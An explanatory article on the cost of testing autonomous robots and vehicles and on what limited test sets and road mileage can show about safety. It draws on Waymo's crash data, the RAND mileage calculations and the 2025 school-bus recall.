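# Testing autonomous robots and vehicles: what it costs, and what smaller test sets do to the evidence for safety

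## What a test costs and what a set of tests can prove

Autonomous robots and vehicles are machines that sense their surroundings and decide how to move without a person directing each action. They include driverless taxis, lane-keeping systems in ordinary cars, drones, robot arms and some spacecraft. Before such a machine enters service, its developers test it by putting it in a chosen situation, letting it act, and comparing its behaviour with what they expected. Engineers call the situation a scenario. It consists of a road or a room, the other vehicles or people there, and environmental conditions that can affect the machine's performance, such as fog, low sun, a wet floor or wind. A collection of test cases is called a test set, or a test suite in software engineering.

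The maker of a system normally states an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system should work. For a driverless taxi, this could be the streets of one city at any hour, but not in snow. Testing has to support a claim about the whole domain, which contains more situations than anyone can try. This problem is milder for ordinary software, because many of its tests take milliseconds and give the same result every time. A robot test can take minutes, and its result can change from one run to the next. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, lists sensor noise, variation in the motors and outside disturbances as sources of this randomness.

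### From simulator to public road

Developers test at several levels of realism, and a more realistic set-up usually costs more, as *Simulation to Reality* (2025) notes for car software. Pure simulation, in which the machine and its surroundings are only computer models, is at the cheap end. Some of these models are very simple, such as the two-dimensional simulator in *Transfer Importance Sampling* (Winkelmann, Vasconi and Müller, 2022), which gives the car's planning software a list of objects and their positions. The paper also used a three-dimensional simulator that renders images for the car's vision software to interpret. A simulator is called high-fidelity if its physics and sensor signals are detailed enough to run the real control software.

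A hardware-in-the-loop test swaps part of the model for real components. Typically the kind of computer that will sit in the vehicle runs the driving software, while a workstation feeds it simulated camera images and receives its steering commands. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, use a bench like this because timing delays and computing errors in real hardware can upset the driving in ways that simulation alone does not reproduce. After the bench come trials of the complete machine, in a laboratory or on a closed track, and finally trials in the open world. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) describes car makers going through simulation, private tracks and public roads in that order. (It also uses "hardware-in-the-loop" for a real car on a road, so readers who compare studies should check which sense the authors have in mind.)

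Cheap simulated tests would be enough if simulators were accurate. The difference between a system's behavior in simulation and in the physical world is called the reality gap, and Chur and colleagues attribute it to factors such as friction, the bending of materials and sensor noise. A system can do better or worse in simulation than in reality. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) found one robot-control program that did very badly in simulation at putting a toy eggplant in a sink but did well on the real arm.

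Winkelmann and colleagues describe the trade-off as one between bias and variance. An unrealistic set-up produces bias, a systematic error between the risk that testers estimate and the risk that appears after release. Too few runs produce variance, which leaves a wide margin of uncertainty around the estimate. Simulation can make the variance very small without reducing the bias, while a few drives on a track give less bias but more variance. Developers therefore rarely rely on a single level of testing. Research, however, concentrates heavily on simulation. Of the 59 papers that Chur and colleagues classed as mainly about the test environment, 43 dealt with simulation and 13 with real-world testing.

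### Where the time and money go

Simulated tests mainly require computing time and the work of building the model. *CARLA-GS* (2026) describes a method that turns recorded camera footage into a virtual scene and then adds dangerous events to it. Reconstructing a short scene from three cameras takes about two hours on one high-end graphics card. A language model takes about a minute to devise an event, and each simulated run usually takes less than a minute. Developers can reuse the scene for many events, which reduces the reconstruction time per test. Each new place, however, needs its own reconstruction.

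Run time also depends on what is in the scene. In experiments with up to 16 other road users, *VAST* (2026) found that simulation time rose with the number of road users, while generating a scene always took less than a tenth of a second. Winkelmann and colleagues needed about 90 seconds per run to simulate one pedestrian stepping into the road, on a graphics card that is now several years old. Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025), in *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, call cost the greatest limiting factor in using simulators for testing, because a test set can contain many thousands of runs. Testers with enough money can shorten the total time by renting more computers and running the tests in parallel.

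A test bench with a real computer in it has to run in real time, so a ten-minute drive takes ten minutes. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) includes this time in a cost score that experts give each bench, then assigns each test to the bench with the lowest score that is still realistic enough for it. Yuan and Kurdahi budget two minutes of setup and ten minutes of running per test, plus 12 hours of an engineer's time to prepare each type of fault by hand, such as dropped camera frames or a flipped bit in memory. For 1,000 runs over 20 fault types, this comes to 200 hours on the bench and 240 hours of preparation. Their language-model tool cuts preparation to ten minutes per fault type, which reduces the total from 440 hours to about 203, of which 200 are still bench time. These figures are planning assumptions rather than measurements, but they give a fair idea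 of the proportions. Yuan and Kurdahi also estimate that the bench hardware costs under $5,000, compared with more than $50,000 for a test car before insurance, maintenance, calibration and safety staff.

Mcity is a mock town for vehicle testing at the University of Michigan. Its *How to schedule time on the test track* lists rates in force since November 2025. A company that is not a member pays $8,652 a day for the whole track, $1,760 for a vehicle and $163 an hour for a driver, so an eight-hour day with one car and one driver costs $11,716. At ten runs an hour, which is a fast pace, each run costs about $146. Members pay roughly half. The track also limits how many tests can run at once, because two dangerous manoeuvres cannot safely share a junction.

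Human labour is usually the largest cost of testing a robot arm, because someone has to reset the scene before each new attempt, for example by putting a lemon back on a plate and closing a drawer. Zhou and colleagues report that the evaluation of OpenVLA, a general-purpose robot-control model, took more than 2,500 trials and more than 100 hours of human labour, or about two and a half minutes per trial. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Rollout to Reset*, timed the resets at 53 seconds each, which adds up to 88 minutes of an operator's time for 100 trials. Their automated system, HALTER, has the arm reset the scene and calls a person when it fails. This cut operator time to 24 minutes but raised the time per episode from 53 to 121 seconds. They consider the slower pace worthwhile because the number of trials a laboratory can run depends more on the availability of operators than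 on how long each trial takes.

Machines also wear, overheat and break. Zhou and colleagues automated resets and scoring, and ran about 850 drawer-opening and drawer-closing trials on one arm in 24 hours with three human interventions. They had to restrict the arm's workspace so that bad control programs would not damage it, restart motors after collisions, and rest the arm for 20 minutes every six hours to let the motors cool. Drones and mobile robots also have to stop to recharge. A laboratory can buy a second arm, but it then needs a second scene that matches the first.

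On public roads, costs are counted by the mile rather than by the test, and the regulator may set a minimum mileage. California's current rules require 50,000 test miles for a light vehicle, or 500,000 for a heavy one, at each phase before a company may move on, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). At an average of 25 miles an hour, 50,000 miles takes 2,000 hours of driving, and in the opening phase all of it needs a safety driver. In its *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025), which set out an earlier draft of the rules, the DMV estimated that manufacturers would also spend $5.8 million on data reporting in the first year.

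### A million combinations

Suppose that ten conditions matter to a driving system, including rain, fog, sun angle, road friction and traffic density, and that engineers divide each into four levels. That gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one minute per run, one simulator would need about two years to test them all, and a thousand in parallel would need about 17 hours. Hardware trials at ten an hour, day and night, would take about twelve years. Yuan and Kurdahi's bench, at 12 minutes a test, would take 24 years. Testing every combination on the test track, at $146 a run, would cost around $150 million.

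The example assumes fewer runs than a thorough test would need, because four levels divide fog coarsely and a single run per combination doesn't show how much the result varies by chance. An eleventh condition with four levels would multiply every figure by four. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes the effort as proportional to the number of parameters, which understates the effort of testing every combination, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. According to the same paper, developers usually respond by running more simulations in parallel, or by looking for the risky scenarios and skipping much of the rest.

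Coverage is the share of a defined list of situations or combinations that a test set includes, so the same tests can have different coverage depending on the list. In the example above, four tests can include every level of every condition if the first sets every condition to level one, the second sets every condition to level two, and so on. These tests cover 100% of the 40 individual levels but only 0.0004% of the combinations. A reader who sees "full coverage" in a test report therefore needs to know what was on the list.

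Test reduction means running only part of a test set, chosen so that the omitted tests seem to add little. Developers rely on it most in regression testing, where they rerun tests after a software change to check whether it broke anything that used to work. Some methods remove tests that look like duplicates, and others keep only the tests that a particular change could affect. Test prioritisation keeps every test and orders them, starting with those most likely to fail. A team that runs out of time misses only the tests at the end of the list and knows which ones they were. Jiang, Sun and Zheng (2025), in *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems*, surveyed 122 studies and found prioritisation the most popular approach, with 65 papers. They explain that picking the tests a change affects is harder for robots than for ordinary programs because the effects of a small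 code edit can cascade through perception, planning and control.

Failure retention, the share of the full set's failing tests that remain in the reduced set, is the natural measure of what a reduction loses, but studies often report other measures. Birchler and colleagues ran a competition in which software tools picked simulated roads likely to make a self-driving car fail. One of their measures was precision, the share of picked roads that did produce a failure. Two tools had similar precision, 80% for ITS4SDC and 74% for DRVN, against 38% for picking at random. But ITS4SDC picked 68 roads per test set on average, and DRVN picked 14. The random picker took about half of each set and caught about 33 failures, which suggests that a typical set contained some 67. On those averages, ITS4SDC kept about four failures in five, while DRVN kept fewer than one in six. These are rough estimates from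 published means, but the difference is far too large for rounding to explain.

### Finding faults and estimating failure rates

People run tests for two purposes that are often confused. Developers want to find faults so they can fix them, while authorities, insurers and passengers want to know how often the system will fail in use. A reduced test set can be excellent for finding faults but nearly worthless for estimating how often the system will fail.

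If a system fails 10 of 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from real use, its failure rate is about 1%. A good reduction tool might pick 100 of those scenarios that include 9 of the 10 failures. The development team then keeps 90% of the failures for a tenth of the cost, which is a good trade. However, the failure rate within the reduced set is 9%, which reflects how the tool chose the scenarios much more than how often the system fails in real use. If the engineers fix the nine faults and the system then passes all 100 scenarios, that doesn't show it is safe, because they repaired it to pass those scenarios and the set leaves out the tenth failure.

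Hard tests can give a cautious answer if they are hard for the system being tested, since a system that copes with difficult cases should also cope with easy ones. Winkelmann and colleagues warn that experts may choose situations that are critical for human drivers but not for the automated vehicle. For example, a camera system may handle a child running into the road but brake for a picture of a child on the back of a bus.

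Statisticians can correct for a deliberate bias towards hard cases if they know how much more likely each scenario was to enter the test set than to occur in real use, and if every situation that can cause a failure had some chance of selection. A tool that deletes tests as redundant gives those tests no chance of selection.

In the hardware-in-the-loop study, Yuan and Kurdahi compared their machine-written tests with tests that engineers had prepared by hand. Both sets ranked the manoeuvres in the same order of sensitivity to dropped camera frames, with overtaking the most sensitive. But when one frame in ten went missing, the car completed 55% of overtaking runs in the hand-made tests and 62% in the generated ones. They say they were looking for the pattern of weaknesses, not identical success rates. The generated tests seem good enough for deciding what to repair next, but an error of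 seven or eight percentage points would be serious in a claim about safety.

Estimating a failure rate directly takes many runs when failures are rare. If a system fails with probability p and testers draw N runs at random from real use, Winkelmann and colleagues give the relative standard deviation of the estimate as √((1−p)/(pN)). Estimating a failure rate of 1% with a relative standard deviation of about 10% therefore takes 9,900 runs. At 90 seconds a run, that is ten days on one graphics card. Estimating a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision takes more than three months.

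This cost may be why test sets serve different purposes at different stages of a product's life. *Bayesian Optimization* accepts testing only the most critical situations for the type approval of established systems, in which an authority certifies that a vehicle design meets the rules and may be sold. For self-driving systems still in development, it also calls for tests of everyday driving. A plausible reason is that years of use have already shown how often an established system fails, whereas testers have to learn this about a new system from the tests.

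### What a run without failures proves

Very often the testers have seen no failures at all. It is still possible to say something about the failure rate. Let p be the probability that the system fails in one trial. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1−p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would be a surprising piece of luck, and by convention statisticians reject any value of p for which the luck required has a probability below 5%. The boundary lies where

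(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1−p). Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1−p) ≈ −p, n is about 3/p. Thirty trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 10%, while 300 rule out rates above about 1% and 3,000 rule out rates above about 0.1%.

A robot that fails one time in twenty has a better than one in five chance of passing thirty trials in a row, so thirty clean trials don't rule out a failure rate that high. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and the testers then need about 470 trials in total to bring it back to 1%. The table calculates total costs from the unit costs in the studies and price list already described.

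| Setting | One test | 300 tests (limit about 1%) | 3,000 tests (limit about 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D simulation, Winkelmann and colleagues | 90 seconds | 7.5 hours | 75 hours |
| Hardware bench, Yuan and Kurdahi | 12 minutes | 60 hours | 600 hours |
| Robot arm, labour only, Zhou and colleagues | 2.4 minutes | 12 hours | 120 hours |
| Test track, non-member, 80 runs a day, Mcity | $146 | $44,000 | $439,000 |

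The formula holds only if the trials are independent, come from the same distribution as real use, and all test the same unchanged system. Testers can easily violate any of these conditions without noticing.

Independence means that one result does not influence another. Running the same scenario 300 times in a deterministic simulator counts as one trial, because every run gives the same result. On a robot arm, faulty resets can undermine independence. HALTER's check on whether the scene was back in its starting state was wrong in 9 of 100 episodes, and Jiang and colleagues note that a wrongly accepted reset can start the next attempt from an incorrect state. The system can also change during the test. Zhou and colleagues ran one control program through 450 trials in about 11 hours. Scores held steady for some eight hours and then dropped, and they attributed the drop to overheated motors.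 A software update also changes the system, so strictly the count of trials goes back to zero unless the developer can show that the change does not matter for the failures in question.

Drawing trials from real use causes a different problem, because real use is mostly uneventful. For their pedestrian scenario, Winkelmann and colleagues combined hourly pedestrian counts with eight and a half years of weather records, and the resulting tests mostly had daylight and clear weather. If thick fog occurs on one trip in 200, and a vehicle fails on all of those trips and no others, its overall failure rate is 0.5%. That is below the limit that 300 clean trials establish, and there is a 22% chance that 300 random trips include no fog. The limit applies to the average over all use, so measuring the failure rate in fog requires a separate count of trials in fog.

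The formula also doesn't account for the reality gap. Three hundred simulated runs without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate only in the simulator. To apply that bound to the road, the developer needs separate evidence that the simulator matches the road in the respects that matter.

The same arithmetic applies to miles if each mile is treated as a trial. Even with no crashes, California's 50,000 miles would rule out only crash rates higher than about one per 17,000 miles. Showing that a system's death rate is no worse than the human benchmark of about 1.09 per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death. A mileage requirement of California's size therefore cannot establish safety by itself. The state also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under the 2025 draft, a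 company applying to deploy its vehicles had to present evidence that they pose no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, and explain to California DMV officials why that evidence supports the claim.

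## Robotaxis: counting miles on public roads

The most direct evidence about a driverless car is its record in ordinary traffic, because there is no reality gap and nobody has to guess which situations matter. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive an enormous distance to build up that record. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated the distance in *Driving to Safety*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. At the time, Google's whole self-driving fleet had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years.

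### How far a fleet would have to drive

Their benchmark is the American human driver. In 2013 crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That is the rate behind the 275 million death-free miles mentioned earlier, again at 95% confidence:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years.

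That is the lowest mileage that would be enough, because it assumes that nobody dies. If there are deaths, the fleet has to drive until there are enough of them to estimate the death rate reliably. The random error in a count of x rare events is about √x, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96/√x on either side of the estimate, as a fraction of the estimate. To bring this down to 20%, x has to be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the hundred cars.

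Showing that the fleet is better than human drivers takes longer still. Suppose its true death rate λ is 20% below the human rate H. The testers want no more than a 5% chance of declaring an improvement that isn't there, and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. Kalra and Paddock use

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²,

which gives 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years. Over that distance human drivers would kill about 124 people and the fleet about 99, and the difference is only just big enough to stand out from chance. If the testers accept a 50% chance of missing a real improvement, the distance falls to 5 billion miles. For an improvement of 5% instead of 20%, it rises to 215 billion.

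| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles, 12.5 years | 3.9 million, 2 months | 1.6 million, 1 month |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion, 400 years | 125 million, 5.7 years | 51 million, 2.3 years |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion, 500 years | 161 million, 7.3 years | 65 million, 3 years |

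Each row requires the same number of events, whatever their type. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the fleet records enough of them in about a seventieth of the distance. Kalra and Paddock point out that even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. The human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries are missing from official statistics.

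A larger fleet can drive the required miles in less time. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, notes that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a company with 10,000 driverless cars on the streets has already released its product, so the public is taking part in the test. Kalra accepts this and calls widespread deployment the true test. She worries that overly strict standards could prevent it.

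### Giving credit for what is known beforehand

Developers know something about a car before it goes on the road, from simulations, track trials and inspection of the design. The RAND calculation leaves out this knowledge, but a Bayesian calculation can include it. It starts from a probability distribution over the possible death rates, called the prior, and updates it as the miles come in. But with few deaths or none, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and nobody can justify a complete distribution.

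In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) ask the assessor for only a few numbers. The assessor names an engineering goal ε, such as a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, and a probability θ that the car already meets it. The method also sets a lower limit on the death rate, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile in the paper's examples, because tyres and engines will sometimes fail however good the software is. Many priors fit these numbers, so Zhao and colleagues prove which one gives the lowest confidence in the final safety claim and use it. They call this method conservative Bayesian inference.

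When there have been no deaths, this worst-case prior puts all its weight on two death rates. A share θ sits exactly at the goal. The rest sits just above p, the rate that the developer wants to rule out, because a car only slightly worse than p is the hardest bad car to expose. For 95% confidence the required distance is then approximately

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε),

where 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. Take p as the human death rate and ε as a hundredth of it. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. The two methods agree at a prior confidence of about 50%, and anyone more doubtful than that has to ask for more miles than RAND did. At 95% the formula gives zero, since the assessor was convinced before the car had moved.

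The distance also grows as the claim approaches the goal, because p − ε shrinks. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor gave no reason to believe the vehicle is safer than that.

After a single death, the theorem with θ at 90% raises the distance needed to claim human-level safety from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The ordinary calculation raises it from 275 million to about 435 million. The theorem's figure rises so much because the worst-case prior moves the share θ from the goal down to the floor, so that "a car that meets the goal" means one that would almost never kill anybody. A death is strong evidence against having such a car. Much of the increase comes from the choice of floor, which nobody can measure. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the distance is 0.9 billion miles instead of 1.6 billion.

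The method can save a developer 206 million miles of driving, but only if other evidence justifies 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple backup system that contains no machine learning and brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional means. This is sensible, though a backup can act only on dangers it detects. The researchers describe supporting such strong priors as an unsolved problem.

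### Formal rules instead of miles

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* against using miles driven as the main evidence of safety. They take the human death rate to be one per million hours of driving and argue that society will accept machines only if they are a thousand times safer. That would mean one death per billion hours, or per 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. They also prove that a system which fails on average once in N trials has a probability of at least e⁻², about 13%, of getting through N trials without failing. So even 30 billion miles without a death would leave considerable doubt, and 95% confidence would take about 90 billion. They argue that the drive would have to start again if a programmer then changed one line of the planning code.

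They don't think simulation solves this. Even if testers have shown that a simulator correctly predicts the crash rate of one driving program, it may be wrong about a new version. The new version might very occasionally make an odd move that confuses the human drivers around it, and if the simulated drivers cannot be confused in that way, the simulator will miss the resulting crashes. They also object to lists of test scenarios, because developers can end up tuning the car to the list.

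Their alternative is a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which turns the legal duty of care into mathematics. The rules should agree with how people read the law, allow the car to drive normally instead of timidly, and be simple enough for engineers to prove that the software obeys them. There would be no crashes if everyone on the road obeyed the rules. Because other people won't, the rules are meant to ensure only that the car never causes a crash and that it leaves room for reasonable mistakes by others. Only the sensing then needs statistical testing, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough for that.

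Their case against mileage depends heavily on the target. One death per million hours is about three times the rate that RAND used, and the factor of a thousand is a judgement about what the public will tolerate. Supporting a claim of human-level safety takes hundreds of millions of miles. A large fleet can drive that many, but they are right that no developer can do it before release.

The saving on the sensing side also depends on the strong assumption that subsystems fail independently. At least two subsystems have to detect each object, so under this assumption the chance that both miss it would be the product of two small probabilities, and each subsystem would have to meet only a fairly loose standard. But heavy rain can degrade several sensors at once, and multiplying the probabilities would then make the risk look much smaller than it is.

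A proof also covers only the rules that somebody wrote down, with parameters that somebody chose. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect regulators to help set those parameters. If a verified checker blocks every planned move that breaks a rule, the guarantee can survive a change to the planner, as long as the checker and its assumptions stay the same. Road miles lack this advantage. Formal rules are therefore a good addition to the road record, but they can't replace it, because only driving in traffic can show that a rule is missing.

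### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a fleet large enough to try the direct approach. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's safety dashboard: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo reported in an earlier update that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, RAND's 275 million miles would take 16 months instead of 12.5 years, but the 8.8 billion miles would still take about 42 years.

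The crash counts come from reports that operators of driverless cars must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo compares them with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It adjusts the human rate to give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of them are never reported to the police. Waymo's count includes every crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault.

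| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. Chance cannot explain reductions of this size. Even with only three serious crashes against 58 expected, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. Missing police reports matter a little more than chance. Waymo relies on these reports to classify a crash as serious, and marks a case as unknown if it doesn't have the report. Three more serious crashes among the unknown cases would lower the reduction to 90%.

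The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers took the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. Further exclusions left 736. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, since the federal rules also covered scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. About 22% met that standard, including doubtful cases.

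Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, a reduction of 68% (interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, though the interval just includes no difference.

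Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

The two studies differ most on the crash rate of human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27, or about 1.9 after the same correction for unreported injuries. With that correction, the two benchmarks for Phoenix are almost identical. The San Francisco gap is probably there because Waymo's cars spend much of their time in dense, crash-prone parts of the city and its method adjusts for this, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area.

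The adjustment is reasonable in principle, but it more than triples the human crash rate in a city that accounts for over half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes. With the IIHS benchmarks for the four cities that both studies cover, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 70% instead of 82%. That is still a large improvement over human drivers, and I trust a range of roughly 70 to 80% more than either exact figure.

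Other objections concern where the cars drive and whether anyone is in them. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers, and nobody publishes the mileage needed to correct for this. Analysts also point out, according to Quartz (2026), that the cars keep to city roads Waymo has mapped in advance. In 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo car was empty, so it had no occupants to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that nearly half of the company's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good defense of the headline result, but it doesn't settle the exact size of the injury reduction.

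Teoh and colleagues also had to get the mileage from Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Other companies release little or no mileage. Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 comparable driverless crashes, but outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate without the mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale but considers the federal data too poor to monitor a large expansion continuously.

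Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths and considers its mileage too small for one. A rough calculation supports this. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than RAND's figure partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so only a count of zero or one would be evidence of a lower rate at the usual 5% significance level.

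### The school buses

American drivers have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past buses that were showing these signals. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report of one such incident in Georgia. In its opening notice, NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already, because the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week.

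NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo submitted, lists 12 citations for passing stopped school buses between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin school district counted more incidents: 19 by early December, according to CBT News, and 20 according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). According to the recall report, the fault was that the software could give more weight to getting out of the way of other vehicles than to staying still for the bus.

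Waymo installed new software in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It announced a recall on 5 December, and NHTSA received the report three days later, according to *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and formally recorded a repair that Waymo had already made. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the repair was sufficient and refused a request from Texas officials to suspend service in school districts.

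The Washington Times (2025) reported, however, that Austin officials knew of at least three incidents after 17 November. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reported that it took up another incident, from 12 January 2026, together with the earlier Austin cases. On 23 January, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. The summary of that case does not mention a school bus, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation into it.

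Almost none of this shows up in the crash statistics, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone has not crashed. Even if all 20 violations over that period had counted as failures, the rate would be at most about one per two million miles. Human drivers have nearly four injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark. As in the earlier example of fog, an average over all driving hides failures in one uncommon situation.

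The failure rate is the number of violations divided by the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus, but the number of encounters is not public. If it were 2,000, for example, the cars would have failed 1% of the time. Showing that the repaired software fails less than once in 1,000 encounters would take about 3,000 encounters without a violation, which a developer could stage at Mcity for the $439,000 already calculated. But because the fault involved making way for other vehicles, a test with a stopped bus and an otherwise empty road might have missed it, and the developer could still have listed school buses as a covered situation.

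### What a software update does to old miles

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. If the August release introduced the fault, the 100 million miles the fleet had driven by July could not have revealed it. Miles driven with one version of the software are evidence about a later version only to the extent that the two behave alike.

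Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that every update resets the mile count to zero. If so, the time needed to rebuild the evidence depends on the kind of harm being measured. At 4 million miles a week, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes a week by Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo's cars have about three, so about a week of driving is enough to show whether a new release is still better than people on that measure. For serious injuries, a release would need about 14 million miles without one, which would take three and a half weeks. For deaths, it would need the full 275 million miles, and Waymo would have to go 16 months without updating the software. All of this evidence comes after the release, while the cars are carrying passengers.

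Waymo pools its results across releases instead of publishing them for each one. On its dashboard, it justifies this by noting that dividing the miles into smaller portions makes every estimate less certain, and that researchers who study older safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, routinely pool data from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the effect Waymo's cars have had on road safety so far, but it doesn't show whether the latest release is safe. To judge that, Waymo relies on its safety case and on tests of each candidate release against acceptance criteria.

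A long series of good releases is still evidence about the company that produces them. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers, close to their own 68%, and they take this as a sign that the company has maintained its safety while the technology changed and the service area grew. It is reasonable to expect a similar average crash rate from the next release. But the August release came from the same company and went through the same approval process, so this expectation doesn't extend to every uncommon situation.

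Zhao and colleagues examined how far a trend in reliability can be trusted, using data from 51 months of Waymo's early road tests. The data contained 528 disengagements, in which control passed from the software to the human safety driver. They fitted several models that predict how reliability improves as engineers fix faults, corrected each model for its past errors, and predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They recommend using such forecasts to plan tests but not to approve a safety-critical system, because the latest change may have broken the trend, and could even have made failures far more frequent, without affecting the forecast until the next failure happens.

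They also describe a case in which miles driven with earlier software would remain more useful as evidence. If a separate safety system prevents most accidents and stays the same while the learned driving software changes, the overall accident rate may stay roughly constant. But the new software can still make different mistakes, including some that the safety system was never designed to catch. The developer therefore still has to rerun tests after each update, and frequent releases rarely leave enough time to run them all.

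## Lane-keeping software: dropping simulated roads that look redundant

Lane-keeping software steers a car along its lane, usually from camera images, while a human driver stays responsible. Its developers have the same problem with updates as Waymo, but they can run most of their tests in a simulator. Each test consists mainly of a road that the simulated car must follow from one end to the other without driving off. Programs can generate thousands of these roads, but many are similar, so developers want to run only some of them after each change.

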